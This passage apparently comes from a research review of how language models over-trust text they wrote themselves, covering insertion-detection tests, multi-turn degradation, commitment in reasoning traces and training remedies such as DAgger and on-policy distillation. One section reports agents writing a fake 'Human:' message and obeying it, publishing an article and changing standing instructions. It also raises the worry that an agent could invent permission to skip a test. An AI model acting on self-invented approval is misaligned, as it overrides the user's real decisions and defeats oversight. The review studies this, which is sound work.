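Even when Opus 4.5 flagged an inserted opening as not its own, it had followed the opening at least four times out of five. It followed an inserted earlier reply about two thirds of the time, and when it returned to its usual preference instead, it usually flagged nothing. Across all models and types of insertion, detecting an insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

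Detection and resistance also depended on different clues. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but resisted it about as much as before. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text went against the model's own preference, so it looks more like the effect of a stable preference than a judgement that someone else's words deserve less weight.

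The model was asked about authorship only after it had finished its answer. It may not have recognised the text as foreign while it was writing, so the 28 per cent doesn't prove that it knowingly followed foreign words. An answer that starts in mid-sentence is also hard to reverse, whoever wrote the opening. In a later test with 14 models, the models almost never commented on replaced replies without being asked, except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which sometimes did.

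How well a model detects insertions depends heavily on the prompt. Under the most favourable conditions, Opus 4.5 detected 95 per cent of the inserted reasoning. But warning models in advance made them label more of their own text as not theirs. In records of programming work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to identify a successful attempt as their own than a failed one, and Opus 4.6 labelled almost everything as not its own, including most of its successes. Some apparent recognition came from hidden tags that the testing software had mistakenly left in GPT-5.2's messages, which Opus 4.5 mentioned as a clue.

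These experiments concern preferences, and a preference for indie games isn't evidence about any outside fact. A test of discounting needs a question with a hidden answer and a guess that carries no information, as in the café example. If the model guesses "burgers" without any information and a customer reports tacos, the probability of a burger café should be 0.1. If another customer had reported the burgers instead, it should be 0.5. A model that gives 0.5 in both cases treats its own guess like a customer's report, even if its output correctly identifies who wrote "burgers". Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ranjan and colleagues made this comparison.

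### When a model takes its own text for an instruction

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, have described cases in which it mistook who wrote a message. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Claude Code for a preview of an article and a list of its five worst errors. It listed the errors, then wrote a message saying that they were intentional and that it should publish the article, which it did. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

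*Edward James Young's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, describes the same thing in agents left to monitor a task by themselves. The agent writes a message that begins with "Human:". Sometimes the message contains an instruction to change how the agent monitors, and the agent carries it out. Young saw this with versions 4.6 and 4.7 of the model. In one example, the message approved saving the agent's changes and altering its standing instructions. When the user interrupted to object, the agent replied that the text had looked like the user's and that it would ignore the message.

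Two faults could produce these exchanges. The model may have written a user's turn itself and then acted on it as if a user had spoken, since an assistant normally does what the latest message asks. Alternatively, the surrounding software may have put the model's text under the user's tag, so that the model read the conversation correctly but the label was wrong. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, argues that the problem is distinct from both hallucination and a lack of limits on what the agent may do. Telling the two faults apart would require the exact tokens the model received, but users see the conversation as the program displays it.

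If a message the model wrote is wrongly tagged as the user's, the model's earlier activations offer little help in detecting the error. They can reveal a word the model didn't write because it fits the model's predictions badly, but the model's own message would usually fit those predictions well. To detect the error, the model would have to treat that good fit as evidence that the user didn't write the message.

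A false instruction can also do more damage than a false fact because it changes what the model treats as allowed. Young worries that an agent could invent a user's permission to skip a test, and so break a rule while appearing to follow instructions.

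## Early commitments in long conversations and reasoning traces

Most of the experiments so far involved a single answer or a one-word reply. In everyday use, a conversation can run for many turns, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. An early mistake can spoil more text in these settings, but the model also has more chances to correct it.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

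People often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this by splitting complete requests into pieces. In one school problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. From the complete request, a model can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user, played by another language model, first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message.

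The researchers ran over 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Scores fell by 39 per cent on average when the request arrived in pieces over several messages. When all the pieces came as a list in one message, the models kept 95 per cent of their original score, so they could do the tasks, and splitting the request had lost little information.

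The models' good runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same request more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model therefore often solved a request in one conversation and failed it in another.

In a further test on four of the tasks, the simulated user ended the divided conversation with a message that repeated all the pieces.

| What the model receives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
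|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all pieces repeated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message in the last row contains the same information as the single message in the second row, yet in the last row GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o mini 18 points lower. The earlier conversation must have caused the difference, but it includes both the user's scattered messages and the model's replies, so we can't tell from this test which of them lowered the scores.

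Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance to the models' own replies. The models proposed complete answers too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, declined about as much as the others. Their replies were 33 per cent longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The effect didn't require a long conversation, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became unreliable even when the request came in two pieces.

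Relying on an earlier assumption can be reasonable if the user has not objected to it. Suppose a model's assumption is right half the time, and users object to a wrong one 60 per cent of the time. If the user does not object, the chance that the assumption is right rises from 0.5 to 0.71. But in the experiments, the simulated user's task was to reveal the next piece of information, so its silence was little evidence that the model had guessed correctly. Part of the loss in performance may come from models treating that silence as approval. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because real users digress and may never supply all the information.

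### Removing the earlier replies

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, directly tested the effect of an assistant's earlier replies by removing them from 350 real conversations. Each conversation had 5 to 10 exchanges between a person and an assistant such as ChatGPT. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply from either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's verdicts on quality and agreed with 74.

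The next table shows how many of the four models did about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. The researchers counted small shortfalls as a match.

| History the model received | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the user's messages | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| No history | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

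After the opening message, 36.4 per cent of users' messages were new requests that stood on their own, 30.5 per cent gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1 per cent referred back without saying what to change. Leaving out the model's earlier replies made little difference for the new requests. For the other two groups, responses generated with the full history usually won, but those generated without the replies still won about 40 per cent of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and about 30 per cent for GPT-5.2.

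In this main comparison, the replies in the history came from the original assistants, so the comparison measures the value of their replies, not the model's own. In an additional run, each model continued from replies it had written itself. The two middle-sized models, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, did better without those replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with the full history.

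Huang and colleagues also looked for "context pollution", in which errors or habits from an earlier reply spread into later ones. In one case, a user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, it wrote correct code. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14 per cent) as polluted. The polluted replies came from 59 of 150 conversations.

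The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. They did this for the three most common kinds of pollution, and all 96 cases disappeared. They conclude that the content of the replies causes pollution, not the length of the context. But a case counts as pollution only if something carries over from an earlier reply, and the unrelated text contained nothing relevant to carry over, so this result was almost guaranteed. Some cases might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the same history.

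### Replies that the next turn needs

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* suggests that systems keep too much conversation history. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) explains when removing it causes problems. If the user's messages together specify the task, the earlier replies add mainly the model's own interpretation. But the model can't carry out a request like "sharpen sentence 2" without the earlier reply that contains the sentence.

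The study compared giving the model the full history with giving it only the user's messages, on tests that differ in this respect. The first uses the divided requests of Laban and colleagues. In CollabLLM, a simulated user starts with a vague request and works it out with the model. In tau2-bench, the model is a customer-service agent that fixes telephone problems, and the results of its diagnostic checks appear only on its own side of the conversation. Each cell gives the score with the full history, then the score with only the user's messages.

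| Test | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided requests | 60.4 → 74.5 | 51.3 → 69.5 | 60.4 → 68.2 |
| CollabLLM | 55.0 → 60.0 | 52.5 → 52.5 | 60.0 → 62.5 |
| tau2-bench | 68.4 → 0.0 | 70.2 → 0.0 | 78.9 → 0.0 |

The gains on divided requests are probably overestimated, because the researchers chose problems on which models had tended to fail. A test on all 107 database problems avoids this selection, and there GPT-5.4 mini still improved from 56 to 69 per cent without the replies. The differences on CollabLLM are at most two problems in 40. The collapse on tau2-bench results from the design, because an agent that can't see its own checks repeats them until it runs out of steps.

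The study also used an auditor, a separate call to a language model that reads the conversation, lists what the user has asked for and checks the replies against that list. GPT-5 mini served as both assistant and auditor. The auditor's effect depended on what was in its input when it made the list.

| What the auditor saw when listing the requirements | Mathematics | Code | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
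| Only the user's messages | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| The replies as well | 40% | 11% | 8% |
| No auditor | 60% | 16% | 4% |

On mathematics and code, results were worse with an auditor that saw the replies than with no auditor. Telling the auditor to ignore the replies did not eliminate the drop. These are single runs on about 20 problems each, but the drop is large in all three. The auditor had written none of the conversation, so a model can adopt a mistaken interpretation just by reading it.

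This also limits the use of summaries, because an accurate summary of a wrong reply repeats the mistake. Huang and colleagues found that one-sentence summaries often worked as well as full replies. On the divided database requests, faithful summaries gave 53 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the full history. The summarising model flagged no mistakes in 340 summaries when its instructions didn't tell it to look for errors.

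To find out which parts of the replies matter, the researchers removed 111 passages one at a time from 30 conversations and had the model write its final answer again. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average, but for 16 passages the removal changed it by at least 25 points up or down, compared with about 9 expected by chance. A few passages seem to have most of the effect, and some of those improve accuracy.

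### Misreading what the user wants

The snowballing experiments concerned false facts, but the conversation studies show that a model can also carry forward a misreading of its task. The most common kind of pollution, with 39 cases, was "intent override", where the model follows the task or assumptions of an earlier reply even though the user has since said something different. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on a piece of code, it wrote another version instead. In a story, a model confused a new location with one from an earlier turn.

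The auditor test is stronger evidence because the auditor's job was to state what the user wanted. Answers based on the auditor's list got worse when it could see the earlier replies, so a wrong reading of the request in those replies affected a new attempt to understand it.

Self-delusion could explain this, with the user's intention as the hidden variable and the model's first reply as its guess. Faithful continuation would look similar. To distinguish the two, researchers could ask the model what the user wants, once with its earlier reply labelled as its own and once with the same reply labelled as somebody else's. None of the three conversation studies varied the label.

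These misreadings also concern single requests in short conversations, so they don't show what happens when an agent misunderstands its goal at the start of a project that lasts for days.

### Growing surer while reasoning

In a reasoning trace, all the text after the question comes from the model unless it uses a tool. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models become more convinced of their first opinion as they reason. By the martingale property, the starting belief shouldn't predict the change, so the researchers fitted a straight line:

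change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It is zero for an ideal reasoner, and a positive score means that higher starting beliefs tend to rise more or fall less. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed in it from 0 to 1. Each score applies to a single step of reasoning, so small values compound. With M = 0.05 at every step, a gap of 0.2 between the model's beliefs on two questions would grow to 0.33 after ten steps.

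The six models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, made forecasts, judged opinions from an online forum and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Asking the models to think critically barely changed the score.

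Forecasts were also less accurate where the score was further from zero. At a score of 0.04, the fitted line predicts forecasts that are less accurate than answering 50 per cent every time. This is a correlation across models and prompts, so something else, such as a weaker model, could cause both the score and the inaccuracy.

Random errors in rating the starting belief can't explain the positive scores, because if GPT-4o rates a starting belief too high, the belief will seem to fall afterwards, which lowers the score. But a model that habitually begins cautiously and ends with a firm verdict would get a positive score even if it favoured that verdict from the start. Like the martingale test, the score misses commitments that go in random directions.

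### Three reasons a trace may not change course

A reasoning trace may keep to its first answer because the model settled on that answer before writing anything, because the early text committed the model to it, or because the model can't find a better answer however it starts. Researchers can test for these explanations in several ways.

| Test | Answer fixed before writing | Early text fixed the answer | Model lacks the ability |
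|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the answer in the network's activations before it writes | Answer is there | Answer isn't there yet | A wrong answer may be there |
| Generate many traces for the same question | Nearly always the same answer | Answers differ between traces | Rarely or never right |
| Replace the start of the trace | Answer stays the same | Answer follows the new start | Wrong with any start that doesn't give the solution away |

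No single test is enough. A wrong answer found in the activations may be the best the model can do. Different answers across traces show that the model can find more than one, but the traces may have diverged late. Replacing the start of a trace tests the effect of early text directly, if researchers also measure how often the model succeeds without any inserted text.

Laban and colleagues' results pass the second test. The models solved the complete requests, and their success when the requests were divided varied greatly from run to run. So neither inability nor an answer fixed in advance can explain most of the drop in success.

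### The car wash

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a case with much less variation. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo ran the question 210 times under five system prompts, half of the time with a reasoning trace. Of the 204 runs that gave an answer, 194 (95 per cent) recommended walking.

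Reasoning barely helped. Nine of the ten correct answers came from the 105 runs with a reasoning trace, but most of those runs still recommended walking. Reasoning seemed to help much more when Jo first limited each run to 1,024 tokens, but that limit cut off 31 traces before they reached an answer. The apparent benefit disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096. Even when one system prompt stated that the car was in the user's driveway, at least 85 per cent of the runs recommended walking.

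Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Just before the model wrote its recommendation, the oracle read "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that recommended walking, compared with 4 of 23 times on unrelated text.

Despite the paper's title, this doesn't show that the model decided before it reasoned, because in runs with a trace it had already written all its reasoning by that point. The start of the reply is the better test. There, the oracle read "walk" in 6 of the 16 runs, and the difference from 4 in 23 could easily be due to chance.

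The oracle also read "walk" in five of the six examined runs that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it at the last moment. The oracle may instead be picking up the topic of walking a short distance, not the model's choice. Its answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. In a check where the text already included the recommendation, it correctly read "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but in only 2 when asked an open-ended question about what the model would answer.

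The model may also fail to account for the need to bring the car. In one trace it only briefly considered where the car was parked. Asking it separately whether a car must be at the car wash would show whether it has this knowledge but doesn't use it. Zhang and colleagues tested their models' false claims in this way. The ten correct answers show that the model can sometimes reach the right conclusion. The study tested one small model on one question, and it shows that reasoning can fail to change an answer, but not why.

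### Decisions before and during the trace

Studies with more data find that models do make some choices early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple readout that predicted whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Changing the model's activity along the direction that represented this decision flipped the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning trace often justified the new decision. The early signal therefore influences the choice, though the low end of that range suggests that other factors may matter too.

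Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models commit to an answer later in other tasks. They measured the probability of the final answer after each step of reasoning. The model typically made temporary guesses, then switched to a stable answer with high confidence, often in a single step. Later steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping at the switch shortened traces by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

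In these traces the answer wasn't settled at the start, so the early reasoning helped determine it. The sudden commitment may be justified, because someone who finishes a calculation correctly should also become sure all at once. The later steps would matter if they corrected a wrong answer, but the answer's unchanging probability suggests that they seldom do.

### How much the first step decides

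The third test replaces the start of the trace. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it on contest mathematics in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They defined the first step as everything up to the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach.

They first measured the correlation between early answers and final accuracy. They generated 64 traces for each of 60 questions and dropped the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining trace, they had the model answer straight after the first step. When that answer was wrong, the full trace's final accuracy was 40 per cent lower on average. This partly reflects the difficulty of the questions. The first step can also be a full attempt at the problem, so we would expect it to predict the result.

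Next, they took a correct explanation, deleted the sentences that stated the answer outright, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace as its first step. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's output, accuracy was 94.8 per cent with the correct version and 28.5 per cent with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, it was 71.4 and 37.0 per cent.

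Both versions used the same question and model, so the altered number caused the drop. But the models may have copied the number without relying on the reasoning around it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes this problem with experiments that damage a chain of reasoning. It proposes that a model reading a finished chain takes its final answer mainly from wherever the text states one, and gives less weight to the working. Qwen3-8B had plenty of room to check the number, since it wrote about 8,000 more tokens after the altered step, but it still ended with a wrong answer in most cases.

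The comparison also lacks a baseline without inserted text. The correct version can't serve as one because it gives away most of the solution. Liao and colleagues included such a baseline in a separate benchmark of 53 questions, each with a faulty first step written by the 7-billion-parameter model. Eight models answered each question with and without the faulty step. Seven of them scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with it, a difference of two to six questions. The largest, Qwen3-235B, scored the same either way.

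Even that model solved only 47 per cent of the questions, so inability explains more of the failures on this benchmark than the faulty start does. The effect of the faulty start may be slightly overstated for some models, because the researchers kept only faulty steps from which two smaller models had failed to recover.

The start of a response matters even without planted errors. Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings of 512 tokens for each question, had a separate scoring model choose the best 16, and completed only those. The most common answer among the 16 was right about as often as the most common answer when all 64 were completed, and this took less than 30 per cent of the computation. This suggests that openings differ in quality and that a scoring model can often detect the difference long before the answer.

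### Whether reasoning models revise

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers could teach a model to abandon a bad start. The clearest sign of this is Qwen3-235B's recovery from faulty first steps, but the benchmark includes no version of the model without such training to compare it with. The other models also wrote longer traces after a faulty step, which suggests some of the extra text was an attempt to recover.

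DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, had the lowest Martingale Score of the six models on opinions and papers without a special prompt. Its scores were still above zero, at 0.05 and 0.07, and He, Shirado and colleagues caution that they haven't systematically studied models trained this way. R1's performance also dropped as much as that of ordinary models in the divided conversations of Laban and colleagues.

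The type of mistake may explain part of this difference. A model can redo a calculation and discover that its first step was wrong. If it has guessed what a user wants, further reasoning won't reveal the answer, and it has to ask.

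## Training a model on its own output

The effect of training a model on its own text depends on how developers use that text. If the text is the target, training mostly reinforces what the model already does. Ortega and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a model is retrained on web text that includes its own output, and conclude that this only confirms the model's delusions. More useful methods use the model's text as context and take the target from elsewhere.

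### Mixing true and generated words

Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling as a remedy for exposure bias. At each position, the network receives either the true previous word or the one it just generated, chosen at random, and the probability of receiving its own word rises as training continues. The method improved results on several tasks, and the researchers used it in their winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition.

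The weakness of this method is that the network must still predict the true word at each position, whatever it has read, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains. Suppose the true text is "she drank the hot tea" and the network writes "tea" where the text has "hot". It then reads "she drank the tea", and its target for the next word is "tea" again.

Scheduled sampling also trains a network to treat reports and guesses alike. Suppose a network trains on the café diaries and, half the time, reads its own guess in place of the diarist's first entry. If "burgers" is the diarist's real first entry, the second entry is "burgers" 82 per cent of the time. If "burgers" is the network's guess, it carries no information about this diarist's café, so the second true entry is "burgers" only 50 per cent of the time. The network can't tell the two cases apart, so it learns to predict "burgers" with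 the average probability, 66 per cent. That is too low after a real entry and too high after a guess. If the network always read its own guesses, it would learn to ignore them.

*PA1-OPD* (2026) fixes the misplaced target during pretraining. The model adds one word of its own to a real passage, and a stronger model supplies the probabilities for what should follow the passage, including the added word.

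### Asking an expert

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had already avoided the misplaced target in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which introduced DAgger. As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes it, the expert and the learner share control in each round, and the expert then labels every situation they reached with the right action. The learner retrains on these labels and all earlier ones. Ross and his colleagues used DAgger to teach programs to steer in a 3D racing game, with a human as the expert, and to play Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

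DAgger addresses unfamiliar context. A car that drifts towards the edge of the road gets a label for that position, which recordings of good drivers would not contain. Counterfactual teaching, the method that Ortega and colleagues propose, also asks an expert about the learner's situations, but its purpose is to remove false evidence about a hidden variable. It works as follows:

1. The program draws the hidden variable, such as the best arm of the slot machine, and shows it to the expert but not to the learner.
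2. The learner gives each possible action a probability and draws its own action from these probabilities.
3. The expert names the action they would have taken at this point. The learner's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that action.
4. The program discards the expert's action and carries out the learner's.
5. The learner sees the outcome, with an ordinary log-loss on its prediction of it, and the next round starts from step 2.

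The penalty in step 3 doesn't depend on which action the learner drew. That action only determines what the expert is asked about next.

The five-arm game shows why this works. Suppose the learner starts by pulling arm 3 in 1,000 training games. It doesn't know which arm is best, so arm 3 is the best in about 200 of them and fails in 50 of those. It also fails in 600 of the other 800. So arm 3 is the best arm in 50 of the 650 games where it fails. The expert would pull it next in 0.6 × 50 + 0.1 × 600 = 90 of these games, so the learner's probability of pulling arm 3 again after a failure moves towards 90/650, or 14 per cent.

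Suppose the expert pulled arm 3 first in 1,000 recorded games. Arm 3 was the best arm in 600 of them, because the expert prefers the best arm. It failed in 150 of those 600 games and in 300 of the other 400. After a failure, the expert pulls the same arm again with probability 0.6 if it is the best arm and 0.1 if it is not. The expert therefore repeated the pull 0.6 × 150 + 0.1 × 300 = 120 times out of 450, or 27 per cent. A predictor that learns from these records repeats its own failed pulls at this higher rate, which is how latching starts.

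### Why recordings are not enough

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert present during training, and Ortega and colleagues explain why recorded games can't replace one. The learner predicts the first action in a record and is scored against the expert's choice. It then draws its own action, and if that differs from the expert's, the record doesn't show what would have happened next.

Switching to another record that begins with the learner's action doesn't solve this. In the two-box game, suppose the expert opened box 1 in the original record and the learner picks box 2. The replacement record comes from a game where the hidden variable has a different value. Every record that begins with box 2 shows a prize there, so the learner would still see a prize after every choice.

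Ortega and colleagues consider learning from recordings alone an open problem. A solution would need assumptions about what the hidden variable might be and how it influenced the expert. For language models, nearly all existing text is a recording of this kind.

### The padlock

A model can learn from the real consequences of its actions instead of from an expert. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* tested this with a padlock that had 15 switches. The player flipped one switch per turn, and the lock opened when all the switches matched a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. A small transformer was trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code. Its training data included the starting position, the flips and a mark for success, but not the code.

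In these records, the lock opened once the expert had finished flipping. The model therefore predicted that its own flips would open the lock too, although it could only guess the last five digits. The researchers measured this delusion as the KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the model's forecast that the lock would open and the correct forecast. The result was 1.3863, the natural logarithm of 4, which is the score for predicting certain success when the true chance is one in four.

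They then had the model play, labelled its failures as failures, and trained it further on these games. The delusion measure fell to 0.1773, about an eighth of its earlier value. The share of locks the model opened rose only slightly, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model trained only on random play opened 0.05 per cent.

A player who flips each of the last five switches at most once passes through no more than six of their 32 combinations, or 19 per cent. Both success rates are close to this figure, so the model probably learned that its flips often fail but did not learn to try many more combinations. In this experiment, self-delusion therefore fell but performance barely improved.

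The method works because the model's flips don't depend on the hidden digits, so its own games show how often an uninformed choice succeeds. Training this way needs neither an expert nor access to the hidden variable, but the real game must supply the outcome. A model that writes a treaty's date usually gets no such feedback.

### Misjudging one's later moves

The same researchers describe a related fault, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model wrongly predicts its own later moves. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A model trains on games in which the players choose at random.

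Random players win with three diamonds in 1/8 of all games and after a first heart in another 1/4, so only a third of winning games start with a diamond. If we ask the model to play like a winner, it also starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then continue with diamonds and be certain to win. It does so because random players usually fail to follow a first diamond with two more.

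Training on its own winning games corrects this. The model now starts with a diamond in 1/3 of its games and wins them all, and starts with a heart in 2/3 and wins half. Half of its wins therefore start with a diamond. After another round of training the share is 2/3, then 4/5, and it approaches 1. The researchers prove that this process leads to the best strategy in any finite game with a win-or-lose result, if the initial model gives every move some probability.

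One test of the idea used noughts and crosses and a small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games. When asked for a win against a random opponent, the model scored 0.71 on average when moving first, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of training on its own games, it scored 0.83. The measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The experiment shows better play but not lower incoherence, which the theory predicts only in the long run.

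### Rewarding the result

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on contexts it produced, making the tokens of better answers more likely and those of worse answers less likely. The padlock researchers suggest that such training helps partly by reducing self-delusion.

This depends on the reward containing information about the hidden variable. If raters don't know what the café serves, their ratings can't show the model that its guess was wrong.

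Rewarding only the final answer also leaves the intermediate steps unchecked. Suppose a model with no information about a café writes that it serves burgers and is known for its beef, and the reward depends only on the dish. The guess is right half the time. After a correct guess, training makes both statements more likely, and after a wrong one it makes both less likely by the same amount. On average nothing changes, and the model keeps adding invented details to its guesses. To discourage this, the reward would have to depend on the details too, or give the model some credit for saying that it doesn't know.

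### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) explains that this method brings the training contexts closer to those the student encounters in use, and that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 use it in post-training.

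Training on the student's own text gives a moderate gain. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) compared training runs that differed only in whether the student or the teacher had written the context. Average accuracy was 1.8 points higher with the student's text, and 3.55 points higher when training used sequences of 4,096 tokens. But the student's text has to be generated during training, and with equal compute the teacher's text could be more efficient. The comparison measured accuracy, not whether the student became less likely to stick to its early claims.

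On-policy distillation doesn't remove self-delusion if the teacher is an ordinary predictor. Suppose the student writes "burgers" as a guess about the café around the corner. A teacher with no information about the café treats the word like any other text and gives "burgers" a probability of 0.82 for the next day. The student then learns the delusion from the teacher in the contexts that contain the student's own guesses.

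*VASPO* (2026) describes a newer variant, on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that is shown something the student can't see, such as a worked solution. The copy then scores the student's text token by token. This is close to counterfactual teaching, with an informed copy in place of the expert. If the copy could see the real menu, its probabilities after the student's guess would depend on the menu rather than the guess.

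An informed teacher can also be a poor example for an uninformed student. Suppose the two-box game let the player look inside a box for a small fee. An expert who knows where the prize is would never pay, so a learner that copies the expert would never look either, even though it needs to. A reward for correct answers would instead favour looking if the prize were worth more than the fee. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes the same problem and notes that a teacher who already has the answer stops hesitating. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that such training can suppress checking and self-correction in reasoning models.

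### Teachers that follow the student's mistakes

The teacher also has to continue text that may already contain an error. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two teachers finish partial answers written by weaker students. They then trained the teachers by reinforcement learning on such partial answers, cut off at random points, and rewarded correct final answers. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics competitions before and after this training.

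| Share of the student's answer given | Qwen3-4B: before | After | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% | 46.6% | 49.1% |
| Half | 28.9% | 49.9% | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| 90 per cent | 22.4% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

Before the training, Qwen3-4B scored 32 points lower after reading half of a student's answer. Its student solved only about one problem in eight, so most of these answers would have ended up wrong. *O²PD* (2026) found a similar decline with a smaller Qwen3 student on easier problems. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as it read more of a student's wrong answer, and the pattern was clearly different for correct answers. The difficulty of the problems alone wouldn't explain this decline, because the problem stays the same as the teacher reads more of the answer.

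After the training, being given half of the student's answer lowered Qwen3-4B's score by less than 5 points. The method is close to training on mistakes followed by corrections, which the researchers who named snowballing had proposed. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the teacher can abandon the reasoning it was given, and the results don't show whether it finds the error or starts again. The text also came from another model, so the results don't show that a model becomes less likely to continue its own mistakes.

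Training on student text also made Qwen3-4B 6.6 points worse at solving problems from scratch, but made it a better teacher. Its student reached 35.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 31.5 per cent with the original teacher. In the other two pairings that Zhang and colleagues tried, the students' accuracy rose by 3.0 and 0.8 points.

In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy distillation where errors should do the most harm, by training Qwen3-1.7B on 904 problems that it often or always got wrong, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the student's probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's. With the same procedure, a smaller model trained on school mathematics problems improved its accuracy from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent.

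Yang and colleagues' explanation is that once the teacher has read a wrong step, it predicts a continuation of that step, and the student learns to do the same. This would be faithful continuation in both models. The explanation fits the declines in the teacher tests, but they didn't examine the teacher's predictions at the errors.

The decline is also less certain than it looks. The main test had only 30 problems, and the untrained student scored 46.7 per cent on one run and 40.0 on two others. If several configurations were compared with the same lucky baseline, the measured change for each would be too negative. The researchers' significance test gives p = 0.0078, but it assumes that the eight results are independent. One of the eight also came from direct imitation of reference solutions rather than on-policy distillation.

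Yang and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers would fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' teachers improved with such a reward, but the teachers had started from another model's text and a broader set of problems.

Even with a perfectly informed teacher, the misspecification barrier still applies if the student can't represent the teacher's behaviour exactly.

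### Erasing uncertain text

Another approach removes a doubtful passage before the model builds on it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* does this during reinforcement learning. The main version splits each answer into eight segments of 1,024 tokens and computes how uncertain the model was in each. If the model was much more uncertain in a segment than in the same segment of its other answers to the question, the program deletes the segment and the model rewrites it from the same point. The model can rewrite a segment up to five times, and the limit on uncertainty rises each time so that it doesn't get stuck.

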